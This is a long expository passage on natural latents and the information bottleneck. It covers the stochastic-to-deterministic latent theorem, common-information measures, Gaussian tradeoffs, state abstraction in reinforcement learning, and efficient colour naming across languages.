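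Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof in *$500 Bounty Problem* in April 2025, and published their own in August. They resampled the latent to make one redundancy error zero, then looked for a latent whose errors could not all be improved. They argued that any two values of such a latent give one of the observables either the same distribution or distributions that do not overlap, so merging the values that give the same distribution leaves a deterministic latent. The first step relied on the resampling theorem, so the proof failed along with it. The forum post announcing *Natural Latents* had cited this proof to justify the paper's use of the deterministic definition without loss of generality, and an update withdrew the claim. The paper's own theorems don't depend on it.

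Harwood and Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), then searched for counterexamples to the conjecture itself. They compared the sum of the three errors for the best deterministic latent with the same sum for the best stochastic latent. The largest ratio of the deterministic sum to the stochastic sum they found was 1.82 for binary observables and about 1.79 for observables with three values. They also came close to a proof for two fair bits. Two kinds of deterministic latent are always available. An empty latent has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), and a copy of one observable has a total error of H(X₁|X₂) or H(X₂|X₁). In many of their examples, the best deterministic latent was hardly better than the best of these.

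A commenter pointed out that this is not true in general. If the observables are two 2k-bit strings that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent, each of these simple latents has an error of k bits, while the shared half is an exact natural latent. A proof therefore needs a way to find structure like the shared half.

Lorell, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026), published a proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. The theorem is that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of the pair satisfies

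I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)]

for every latent Λ. The same C works however many values the observables have. The proof is written for the proof checker Lean, which confirms each step. It is so unwieldy that Lorell declined to put it into prose. Another researcher, who had formalised the conjecture independently, confirmed that the proof also establishes that version of the statement.

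The first proof gave C = 1771. Improvements posted in the discussion lowered it to 698 and then to 96. Another proof shows that C must be at least about 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to lie between 2 and 5.

For now, the size of C limits the theorem's usefulness. With C = 96, if a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, some deterministic latent has an error of at most 0.096 bits. But the empty latent and the two copies are always available, so the theorem improves on them only if the stochastic error is less than 1/96 of the smallest of their errors. A proof with a constant near 2 would be useful for far noisier observables. Another Lean proof extends the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number.

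The theorem concerns the sum of the errors, and a stronger version that treats them separately is false. There is not always a deterministic latent whose mediation error is no higher than the stochastic latent's and whose redundancy errors are at most a constant times larger. A counterexample in the discussion uses the noisy bit from earlier, with X₂ a copy of X₁ that is wrong one time in ten. Let Λ reveal X₁ one time in a hundred and be blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its redundancy error is 0.005 bits. The empty latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is slightly too high, and every other deterministic latent has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times that of Λ. This ratio grows without limit as Λ reveals X₁ more rarely.

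The failure disappears if the deterministic latent is allowed a slightly higher mediation error, because the empty latent then meets the threshold. A stochastic latent can mix two deterministic ones in any proportion and so achieve every tradeoff between their errors, but only finitely many deterministic latents are available.

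## How are the bottleneck curve and the error thresholds related?

A bottleneck representation T is also a latent for the observables X and Y, so it has a mediation error and two redundancy errors. One redundancy error is always zero because T depends on X alone. The rate and the relevance determine the other two errors, and minimising the bottleneck objective is the same as minimising a weighted sum of them. The information curve therefore shows which pairs of error thresholds a representation of this kind can meet. A natural latent that depends on both observables can have lower errors than any point on the curve.

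### The objective as a weighted sum of errors

Let X be the first observable and Y the second. In the stochastic version, one redundancy error is I(T;Y|X), the information that Y adds about T once X is known. This error is zero for any bottleneck variable T, because T depends on Y only through X. Conversely, any latent Λ with I(Λ;Y|X) = 0 depends on Y only through X, so it is a possible bottleneck encoder.

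The mediation error is the loss of relevance, by the identity behind Kullback and Leibler's result:

ε_med = I(X;Y|T) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y).

For the other redundancy error, split the information that T has about the pair (X, Y) in two ways:

I(X;T) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

The second term is zero, so

ε_red = I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y).

Substituting both errors into the bottleneck objective gives

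I(X;T) − βI(T;Y) = ε_red + (β − 1)ε_med − (β − 1)I(X;Y).

The last term does not depend on T, so minimising the objective means minimising ε_red + (β − 1)ε_med. One bit of mediation error therefore counts as much as β − 1 bits of redundancy error, and at β = 2 the two errors count equally. When β ≤ 1, reducing the mediation error does not lower the objective, so an encoder that discards everything is optimal.

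This identity follows from the definitions, and its redundancy half was already known in machine learning. In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, Fischer (2020) proposed minimising I(X;T|Y) − γI(T;Y) and noted that this matches the original bottleneck for γ = β − 1. Fischer preferred this form because I(X;T|Y) directly measures how much T holds about X beyond what it tells you about Y. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) calls the same quantity "redundant information", meaning superfluous information. Wentworth and Lorell instead call a latent redundant when either observable reveals it, and such a latent has none of this superfluous information.

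Fischer's ideal representation satisfies I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), so both errors are zero and T is an exact natural latent in the stochastic sense. Relevance can equal rate even when X does not determine Y, although Fischer writes that it cannot. For example, if X and Y each consist of one shared bit and one private bit, neither variable determines the other, but the shared bit has a rate and a relevance of 1 bit, which is all the information X contains about Y.

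The deterministic bottleneck, which penalises H(T) instead of the rate, fits the deterministic definition of redundancy in the same way. Its objective equals H(T|Y) + (β − 1)ε_med plus a constant, where H(T|Y) is the redundancy error I(X;T|Y) plus the randomness H(T|X) that the encoder adds.

### Which thresholds can a representation meet?

A pair of thresholds defines a box in the plane of the two errors, with one corner at the origin. Some T meets both thresholds exactly when the box reaches the information curve, redrawn in terms of errors. For the noisy bit, where Y differs from X one time in ten, the points computed earlier become:

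| β | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.56 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.456 | 0.044 |
| 1.66 | 0.358 | 0.105 |
| 1.79 | 0.228 | 0.197 |
| 2.03 | 0.115 | 0.298 |
| 2.72 | 0.025 | 0.413 |
| T is a copy of X | 0 | 0.469 |

The encoder at β = 1.79 meets thresholds of 0.3 bits for mediation and 0.2 bits for redundancy, but no encoder meets thresholds of 0.2 bits for both. The errors are linear in rate and relevance, so the concave information curve becomes a convex curve when redundancy error is plotted against mediation error. Each equal reduction in mediation error therefore adds more redundancy error than the last. The slope of the curve is −(β − 1).

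The two errors are equal when the rate I(X;T) equals I(X;Y). In this example, the encoder at that rate flips X with probability 0.1, like the second person in the witness example. Both errors are then 0.211 bits, so no T computed from X alone can meet a single threshold below 0.211 bits on both errors.

At the sufficient end of the curve, the mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is H(S|Y), where S is the minimal sufficient statistic. The redundancy error can be large. For example, it is 0.92 − 0.25 = 0.67 bits in the process where a 1 always follows a 0, because the future alone often does not reveal the causal state. If Y is a function of X, S is a relabelling of Y and H(S|Y) is zero, so the curve reaches the origin.

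### Latents that depend on both observables

A general latent Λ for observables X₁ and X₂ has three errors, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, studied these three numbers for a problem in cryptography. Two parties want to generate samples of dependent variables, and neither should learn more about the other's sample than its own sample reveals. They define the region of tension as the set of triples that some latent attains, together with all larger triples. This region is convex, and it contains the origin exactly when an exact natural latent exists. The bottleneck curve is the edge of the region in the plane where one redundancy error is zero.

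They also gave the redundancy errors a practical meaning. Two observers see long sequences of independent draws, one of X₁ and the other of X₂, and want to agree on a common string. A helper who sees both sequences can send each observer a message. For them to agree on a string that carries the information in Λ, the helper has to send I(Λ;X₂|X₁) bits per draw to the first observer and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) to the second. The mediation error is the dependence per draw that remains between the sequences once both observers know the string.

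Small changes in the probabilities change the errors only slightly, provided the observables do not have too many values. If two joint distributions differ by at most η in the probability of every event, the errors of a given latent differ by at most 2h(η) + η log₂ k bits, where k is the number of values of the observable that has more. For the million-bit channel, where Alice is almost sure that it works and Bob gives this a probability of 0.999, the bound allows a difference of about 1,000 bits, which matches the gap between their redundancy errors.

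Two classical quantities describe what happens when one kind of error is zero. The first comes from Peter Gács and János Körner, who asked in 1973 how much randomness the two observers can agree on without a helper. They proved that longer sequences do not raise the rate, so the answer is the entropy of the most informative variable that each observer can compute from a single draw. This variable is the block label from the discussion of exact natural latents, and a little noise destroys it. Its entropy is called the Gács–Körner common information. A latent without redundancy errors has at most that much information about the observables, so its mediation error is at least I(X₁;X₂) minus that quantity. For the noisy bit, and for Gaussian variables with a correlation strictly between 0 and 1, the Gács–Körner common information is zero, so such a latent explains none of the dependence.

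In 1975, Aaron Wyner defined what is now called the Wyner common information, the lowest I(Λ;X₁,X₂) of any latent Λ with zero mediation error. *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation* (Tan, 2021) presents Wyner's result as a problem about two separate machines that receive the same random bits. One machine outputs a sequence of X₁ values and the other a sequence of X₂ values, and together the sequences should have nearly the right joint distribution. The Wyner common information is the lowest number of shared bits per (X₁,X₂) pair that makes this possible. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) gives an example in which the machines need more shared bits to match the distribution exactly.

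*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) sorts the many definitions of common information into two families. One requires each observable to reveal the common part (redundancy), and the other requires the observables to be independent given the common part (mediation). The Gács–Körner common information is at most the mutual information, which is at most the Wyner common information. All three are equal exactly when an exact natural latent exists. *Extended Gray–Wyner System with Complementary Causal Side Information* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) describes the region of attainable triples of I(X₁;Λ), I(X₂;Λ) and I(X₁,X₂;Λ), whose extreme points include the Gács–Körner and Wyner quantities and the information bottleneck.

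### The sum rule

The three errors obey an identity that holds for every latent and every joint distribution with finite information. By the chain rule,

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(Λ;X₂).

Splitting the information that Λ and X₁ together have about X₂ in two ways gives

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ) − I(X₁;X₂).

When you add the two lines, I(Λ;X₂) cancels:

total redundancy error = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + mediation error.

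For a fixed mediation error, the latent with the least information about the observables therefore has the lowest total redundancy error. If the mediation error is zero, the lowest possible total is the Wyner common information minus the mutual information, as Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran also state.

For the noisy bit, a copy of X₁ has a total redundancy error of 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits. Wyner's latent has a smaller error. It is a fair bit, and X₁ and X₂ are copies of it with independent flips of probability 0.053, so they differ one time in ten. It has 0.873 bits of information about the observables, so its total redundancy error is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, or 0.171 on each side. To sample it from the observables, you report their common value when they agree (flipped 0.3 per cent of the time) and toss a fair coin when they differ. This requires both bits, so a bottleneck encoder, which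 sees only X₁, cannot do it.

Raising the error rate in the first case reduces the sum of all three errors further:

| Latent for the noisy bit | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Bottleneck at β = 2 | 0.124 | 0 and 0.289 | 0.413 |
| Wyner's latent | 0 | 0.171 and 0.171 | 0.342 |
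| Same form, 4 per cent error | 0.064 | 0.102 and 0.102 | 0.269 |

At an error rate of 5.6 per cent, all three errors are about 0.09 bits. The best representation computed from X₁ alone needed a threshold of 0.211 bits, more than twice as large.

Such latents are hard to find in general. *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) proves that the problem is intractable in the worst case, even with zero mediation error. The difficulty comes from the mediation condition, because averaging two encoders that satisfy it can give one that does not. Exact solutions exist for only a few distributions, including the Gaussian.

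### The Gaussian tradeoff

Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, allowed a mediation error of up to δ and found the least information that a latent can then have about two Gaussian observables with correlation ρ. In bits, it is

½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)(1 − r) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + r))], where r = √(1 − 2^(−2δ)).

Here ρ is positive, and r is the correlation between the observables given the latent. Sula and Gastpar proved that a Gaussian latent is optimal. Their latent is a standard normal Λ such that each observable equals σΛ plus noise, where σ² = (ρ − r)/(1 − r) and the two noise terms have correlation r.

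Now insert this formula into the sum rule. The mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) and the mediation error is δ = −½ log₂(1 − r²), so most factors cancel, and the total redundancy error is log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)]. Sula and Gastpar's latent divides it equally, so each redundancy error is

½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)].

No latent with the same mediation error can make the larger of its two redundancy errors smaller than this.

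The Gaussian bottleneck's formulas for rate and relevance give a mediation error of ½ log₂[β/(β − 1)], so β = 1/r². The redundancy error is log₂(ρ/r). The next table compares the two for ρ = 0.8, where the observables share 0.737 bits.

| Mediation error δ (bits) | Remaining correlation r | Each redundancy error, general latent (bits) | Redundancy error, bottleneck (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.424 | infinite |
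| 0.05 | 0.259 | 0.258 | 1.628 |
| 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.202 | 1.153 |
| 0.159 | 0.444 | 0.159 | 0.848 |
| 0.40 | 0.652 | 0.062 | 0.294 |
| 0.737 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

The bottleneck's redundancy error is infinite at zero mediation error because T must then specify X₁ to unlimited precision, and most of X₁'s digits cannot be recovered from X₂. A latent that depends on both observables can leave those digits out.

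The redundancy errors fall fastest when the mediation error is first allowed to rise above zero. Accepting a mediation error of 0.05 bits, 7 per cent of the shared information, reduces each redundancy error from 0.424 to 0.258 bits. At the other end of the curve, a latent explains eight bits of dependence for each bit it adds to either redundancy error.

With zero mediation error, each redundancy error is ½ log₂(1 + ρ), which rises towards half a bit as the correlation ρ approaches 1, even though the observables become nearly identical. Each observable is a noisy reading of Λ. The noise shrinks as ρ rises, but a second reading still almost halves the variance of the best estimate of Λ, so it adds about half a bit, just as the second batch of coin flips did for the bias.

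At ρ = 1, the observables are identical, X₁ is an exact natural latent, and the redundancy errors drop to zero. Just below 1, the errors are close to half a bit, but the observables share much more information than that, 4.5 bits at ρ = 0.999.

If a single threshold applies to all three errors, the best latent has equal errors. Setting the two formulas equal gives r = ρ/(1 + ρ), and each error is then

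½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)² / (1 + 2ρ)].

This is 0.159 bits at ρ = 0.8 and approaches ½ log₂(4/3), or 0.208 bits, as ρ approaches 1. So for highly correlated Gaussian observables, no latent is natural at a threshold below about a fifth of a bit. The bottleneck needs 0.357 bits at ρ = 0.8, and this rises toward half a bit as ρ approaches 1.

For vector observables, Sula and Gastpar divide the mediation error among the independent pairs given by canonical correlation analysis. Every pair the latent describes has the same remaining dependence, and the latent omits any pair whose total dependence is below that level. The Gaussian bottleneck follows the same rule, because its mediation error along each direction the latent describes depends only on β. For two pairs with correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the weaker pair shares 0.208 bits. Both methods drop it once the remaining dependence in the stronger pair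 reaches 0.208 bits, which happens at β = 4 for the bottleneck.

### Deterministic latents

If Λ is a function of the two observables, its information about them is its entropy, and the sum rule becomes

H(Λ|X₁) + H(Λ|X₂) = H(Λ) − I(X₁;X₂) + mediation error.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* uses the same relations to describe a tradeoff curve for deterministic latents. At a fixed entropy, the mediation error and the total redundancy error both fall as I(Λ;X₁) + I(Λ;X₂) rises. The entropy corresponds to the rate and this sum to the relevance. The argument assumes that some function of the observables has the chosen entropy, which is often false for variables with few values.

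For the noisy bit, only three kinds of deterministic latent are worth considering. The empty latent and the copy are in the table above, and the third records whether both bits are 1. Its mediation error is 0.007 bits and its redundancy errors are 0.234 bits each. Every non-constant deterministic latent has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, so the lowest single threshold that any of them can meet is 0.234 bits, while the random latent above meets a threshold of 0.09 bits.

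The ratio of 1.82 that Harwood and Gillen found between the summed errors of the best deterministic and stochastic latents comes from two fair bits that differ with probability q. When q is below 11 per cent, the best deterministic latent is a copy of one bit, and its errors add up to h(q). Above 11 per cent, it is the empty latent, and its errors add up to 1 − h(q). Both sums are 0.5 bits when q is 11 per cent. The best stochastic latent they found has the form described above, with a coin toss when the bits differ, and its errors add up to 0.275 bits at the same q, which gives the ratio of 1.82. When q is at least 25 per cent, the correlation between the bits is ½ or less, and a small amount of information in the latent raises the sum of the errors. The best stochastic latent is then also the empty one, and the ratio is 1.

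Harwood and Gillen confirmed with second derivatives that their latent for fair bits is a local optimum, but they did not prove it is the best overall. For observables with three values, an outer search varied the joint distribution while an inner search looked for the best latents for each distribution, and the inner search sometimes got stuck. Since the constant must be at least about 1.948, these searches missed the worst cases.

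## Is the curve a better model of approximate abstraction than a threshold?

The curve describes what a summary loses better than a threshold does, and it exists for any pair of variables. A threshold is better for proving that two agents have the same abstraction, but only some systems can meet a strict one.

| Question | Information curve | Error thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Does a solution always exist? | Yes, but it may be empty | Only if ε is large enough |
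| Who chooses the scale? | The user, through β | The user, through ε |
| Is the answer unique? | Not in general | Yes, to within a few ε |
| Do errors compose? | Losses add exactly, but the result may lie below the curve | Upper bounds add |
| Can two agents translate? | No general guarantee | Yes, if they agree on the probabilities |
| Does the user have to name a target? | Yes | No, but the user has to divide the system into parts |
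| Can one estimate it from data? | Fairly easily for a small T | A small mediation error takes many samples to confirm |

### Existence and scale

Wentworth and Lorell give three flips of a coin with unknown bias as an example of a system without a natural latent. The flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip reveals little about the bias. A latent that one can read off each flip alone would have to match the first flip, which the other two don't determine.

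This conclusion depends on ε. If all biases are equally likely, the entropies of the three flips add up to 3 bits and their joint entropy is 2.79 bits, so the empty latent has a mediation error of 0.21 bits. At any ε above that, the empty latent counts as a natural latent, even though it carries no information about the flips. The bottleneck gives a best T for each β. If X is the first flip and Y the other two, the best T is empty up to β = 6 and a noisy copy of the first flip after that.

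Wentworth and Lorell count a coin's bias as a natural latent when 1,000 flips are split into two halves, because either half gives a fairly precise estimate of it. The halves share about 3.4 bits of information, but the bias again has a redundancy error of about half a bit. It therefore qualifies at a threshold of 0.6 bits but not at 0.4, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

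Users can choose β as freely as a threshold, but if they choose badly they can at least see how much relevance is lost. However, a value of β does not carry over from one data set to another, as the experiments with noisy labels showed. A threshold is always measured in bits, although an error of 0.1 bits is small if the parts share ten bits and large if they share 0.2.

### Does the curve have an elbow?

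An informal argument on the forum LessWrong is that one can find the right β from the data. One can list the features of X in order of importance, much as a series of polynomials approximates a function with ever smaller corrections. Software for such series finds the point where the coefficients stop shrinking and drops the terms after it. On this view, β sets a similar cutoff in the description of X, and the best cutoff is the "elbow" where further bits stop being useful. For a handwritten 7, the arrangement of the strokes comes before the cutoff, and their slant and thickness come after it. To find the elbow, one compresses X more and more until predictions suddenly get worse.

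Many curves have no such point. For Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, differentiating the formula for the curve gives its slope at a rate of R bits:

slope = 1 / (1 + 4^R (1 − ρ²)/ρ²).

At ρ = 0.8, the slope is 0.64 at the start, 0.31 after one bit, 0.10 after two and 0.03 after three. Each bit is less useful than the one before, but there is no point where bits abruptly become useless. Stronger correlations keep the slope near 1 for longer, but it always takes 3.2 bits to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. This fall would look like a sharp corner on a plot covering a hundred bits and a gentle bend on one covering five, so it is hard to judge by eye how sharp an elbow is.

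An elbow can be informative when the curve has one. The curve has the sharpest possible elbow, rising with slope 1 up to I(X;Y) and then staying flat, exactly when X and Y have an exact natural latent. Keeping both errors below a small threshold requires the curve to pass close to that corner.

An elbow can also mark a real feature of the problem at a T that a strict threshold would reject. In the earlier example with two bits, whose correlations with the target were 0.8 and 0.4, the slope falls from 0.37 to 0.16 while the rate rises only from 0.92 to 1.00 bits. At that elbow, T is almost a copy of the first bit, with a mediation error of 0.12 bits and a redundancy error of 0.47 bits. The range of β over which T hardly changes is a better sign of such a feature than the shape of the plotted curve, because it does not depend on the axes.

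*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, lists the stronger claim that the abstractions most cognitive systems use form a roughly discrete set. In the review's example, one system might track a rotating gear's speed and another its temperature, but hardly any system tracks an arbitrary weighted sum of the two. The bottleneck does not generally support this claim, since its optimal encoders usually change continuously with β. The review considers the deterministic bottleneck closer in spirit to Wentworth's ideas, and that version has only finitely many solutions when X is finite.

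### Agreement between agents

Translation is the main reason to prefer thresholds. Wentworth and Lorell argue from how people learn words. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into dogs and non-dogs, so examples alone could never single out the right one. Yet people understand the word "dog" after seeing someone point at one to five dogs. Most of the learning must therefore happen before anyone points, when different people notice the same patterns in different dogs. This requires variables that one can recover from many separate samples, which is the redundancy condition.

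A reader objected in the discussion that a child who learns "dog" already has concepts such as animal, head and leg, so only a few attributes are left to settle. This weakens the argument for a single word, but people also have to share the earlier concepts, so the same question arises for them. The argument shows that some redundancy is necessary, but not that shared concepts satisfy mediation, which the uniqueness theorem also requires.

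Two agents on the information curve have no such guarantee. Even with the same probabilities and the same β, they can hold unrelated summaries, as in the example of two fair bits and an exact copy. Their losses are easier to track, though, because if T₂ is a summary of T₁, the total loss of relevance is exactly the sum of the losses at the two steps. Threshold proofs instead add upper bounds, which may be far from the actual loss. But T₂ may lie below the curve, because successive refinement can fail.

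The guarantee for thresholds can also fail, as in the million-bit channel example, if the agents only nearly agree on the probabilities. Agents who learn from different data never agree exactly.

### Targets and parts

The bottleneck requires a target Y, and different targets give different summaries of the same X. A natural latent treats the observables alike and requires no target, but the user has to decide what the observables are.

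In Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the choice of parts affects whether there is a natural latent and what it contains. A single dog may have three legs, so you cannot learn from it that dogs usually have four, but you can from a random group of a thousand dogs. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat large groups of dogs as the parts. In a magnet, neighbouring atoms influence each other directly, and no latent makes them independent. Distant regions of a strongly magnetised piece are independent given the overall direction of magnetisation, which is then a natural latent. If two pistons press against each other, only the pressure is a natural latent across both, while within each piston the latent also includes the temperature and the density. Wentworth and Lorell expect many divisions of a system to give about the same latent. They discuss the pistons as an exception, but there the division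 corresponds to a real difference between the two gases.

Another reader objected that abstractions matter because of what they let an agent do. Being able to turn a whole gear by pushing one tooth is different from being able to predict the whole gear from one tooth. Unlike mediation and redundancy, a target can express such a purpose.

### Estimation

Both methods need mutual information, and estimates from samples are too high on average because chance fluctuations look like dependence. For two independent variables with k₁ and k₂ values and n samples, the excess is about (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. With 100 values each and 100,000 samples, the excess is about 0.07 bits.

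For a fixed T with two values, the excess in I(T;Y) is only 0.0007 bits. Moderate data are therefore enough to compare small summaries by relevance, although choosing the best of many on the same sample adds further bias. The mediation error is harder to check because it involves I(X;Y). In this example, confirming an error below 0.01 bits without bias correction takes more than 700,000 samples.

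### State abstraction in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried both methods on the same problem. An agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A state abstraction merges states so that the agent has fewer to learn about. The problem is to determine how much reward the agent loses when states are merged.

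Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, fixed a threshold. Each action in a state has a value, which is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes this action and acts optimally afterwards. Their first rule allows two states to merge only if the values of every action differ by at most ε. An agent that plans optimally with the merged states then loses at most

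2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, whatever state it starts from. They proved similar bounds for three other rules. One compares rewards and transitions directly, and its bound also grows with the number of states.

This worst-case guarantee is useful only when ε is very small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. The bound reaches 100 at ε = 0.005, so it is uninformative at or above that threshold. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, ε must be 0.0005 or less, which is one part in 200,000 of the range of values. A threshold on one kind of error also does not determine a unique abstraction. If three states have values of 0, 0.6ε and 1.2ε for some action, the middle one can be grouped with either of the others, but all three cannot be grouped together.

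Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, used the deterministic bottleneck instead. They assumed that an expert demonstrates the task, and took the state as X and the expert's action as Y. Their method minimises the entropy of the merged state plus β times the divergence between the expert's policy and the policy the merged states allow. Their actual goal was to minimise the number of merged states plus β times the lost value, but no efficient method for this was known. Their main theorem is that a function of the bottleneck objective is an upper bound on this quantity. Their algorithm finds only a local minimum of the bottleneck objective.

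The proof relies on a lemma that bounds the average loss of value between two policies by √(2k) times the highest possible value, where k is their average divergence in nats. The lemma is false in general because small errors compound. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while another permanently ends all rewards. With γ = 0.99, an expert who always takes the first action has a value of 100, and a policy that takes the second action one time in a hundred has a value of about 50. Their divergence is 0.01 nats, so the lemma would allow a loss of only 14. A correct bound on the loss of value from the start state is √(k/2) times the highest value, divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, this bound is informative only when k is below 0.0002 nats. So the bottleneck version is about as demanding as the threshold version, and it covers only the situations the expert meets.

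In practice, the method did much better than the bounds guarantee. Abel and colleagues ran it 500 times on Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid with four connected rooms and a reward in one corner, with β between 0 and 4. With a single merged state, the agent lost about 0.45 in value. Two merged states were nearly enough to match the expert, and from β = 1 on, the loss was close to zero. Larger values of β produced up to nine merged states without improving the policy. The curve has an elbow here because the expert has only four actions. In a neural-network version tested on the Atari game Breakout, a higher β brought the agent closer to the expert, but its score stayed below the expert's.

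The method's weakness is that it aims to keep only the information needed to predict the expert's actions. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) argues that the merged states can represent only the policies they came from, so an agent cannot use them to plan for a new task. Merging states with similar rewards and transitions keeps more of the task's structure, but it usually merges fewer states because it preserves distinctions that the expert's actions ignore.

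### Colour names across languages

The best evidence that the curve describes actual abstractions comes from colour words. Some languages have three basic colour terms and others have more than ten. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) asked in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* whether these colour vocabularies lie near the information curve.

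They used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, along with data for American English. A speaker has a particular chip in mind but perceives it only approximately, so the meaning is a bell-shaped distribution over similar colours. The speaker then chooses a word, and the listener infers a distribution over colours from it. The meaning is X, the word is T and the colour is Y. The rate measures the complexity of the vocabulary, and the relevance measures how accurately the listener understands.

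For each language, they found the β at which its excess in the bottleneck objective was smallest and divided this excess by β to get the language's deviation. To avoid overfitting, they used four fifths of the languages to estimate how often speakers need each colour and tested the rest. The deviation averaged 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour terms. The languages also resembled the optimal systems at their own β, with a dissimilarity score of 0.18 against 0.47 for the older theory. A single parameter per language therefore accounts for much of the variation. The optimal systems gain new colour categories through phase transitions as β rises.

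This is strong evidence that colour vocabularies are efficient, but weaker evidence that efficiency explains their particular categories. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies by placing three to ten category centres at random among the chips. They kept only those whose complexity was within the range of the surveyed languages, from 0.84 to 2.65 bits. All lay close to the curve, on average closer than the human languages, yet 38 per cent resembled none of the surveyed languages. Many different vocabularies are thus nearly optimal at the same rate.

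*On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) found that efficiency excludes other vocabularies. The study compared efficiency with a rival idea, that colour categories are convex, meaning that any colour between two members of a category also belongs to it. Imel and Zaslavsky generated 971,525 perfectly convex vocabularies by searching for inaccurate ones, and many of these lay far from the curve. They also shifted each real vocabulary around the colour circle in 39 steps. The shifted versions remained highly convex, and efficiency distinguished them from the real ones better than convexity did. Adding convexity to efficiency hardly improved the result.

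The two studies are compatible because Carlsson and colleagues randomly drew compact categories, which do well in this colour space, while Imel and Zaslavsky deliberately searched for bad vocabularies. Being near the curve therefore rules out badly arranged categories but still allows many good arrangements. Calling a vocabulary near-optimal also requires a cutoff for how near is enough, which reintroduces a threshold.

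A vocabulary's position near the curve does not show how it got there either. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' vocabularies also ended up near the curve, which depended on the networks having to communicate with discrete symbols. Human biology is therefore not necessary for efficiency. Carlsson and colleagues point out that some of these vocabularies differed from human ones. In their own simulations, networks both learned from the previous generation and communicated with each other, and their vocabularies were more human-like than random ones of similar efficiency.

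The result also depends on modelling choices. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) notes that bottleneck studies usually assume a listener who interprets words perfectly and a noiseless channel, which is not always realistic. The choice of Y matters too. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* groups colours by how well they identify objects in photographs, and reports that the groups only partly match natural colour terms. Zaslavsky and colleagues used naming data to estimate how often speakers need to refer to each colour, so their curve partly depended on the languages they tested.

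Researchers have extended the approach beyond colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) found near-optimal trade-offs for container names, and *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists applications to pronouns, words such as "this" and "that", and tense markers.

The spread of the languages along the curve matters more for choosing between curve and threshold than their closeness to it. The most complex vocabulary in the survey has about three times the rate of the simplest. If colours had one natural latent with a small error, we would expect languages to settle on it. Small thresholds are also hardest to meet in a continuous space without gaps, as in the Gaussian example. In such domains, the curve describes human abstractions better than a threshold does.

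### Human and language-model categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) applies a related trade-off to language models. The researchers collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. They then clustered the embeddings of these items (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model) from more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters.

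The clusters agreed with the human categories well above chance, with a score that peaked at about 0.55 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models did much worse at capturing typicality, the degree to which something is a good example of its category, as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Most models' correlations with human ratings were below 0.2. The clusters scored better than the human categories on the trade-off between compression and meaning. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, whereas humans keep "inefficient" categories because these support flexible reasoning.

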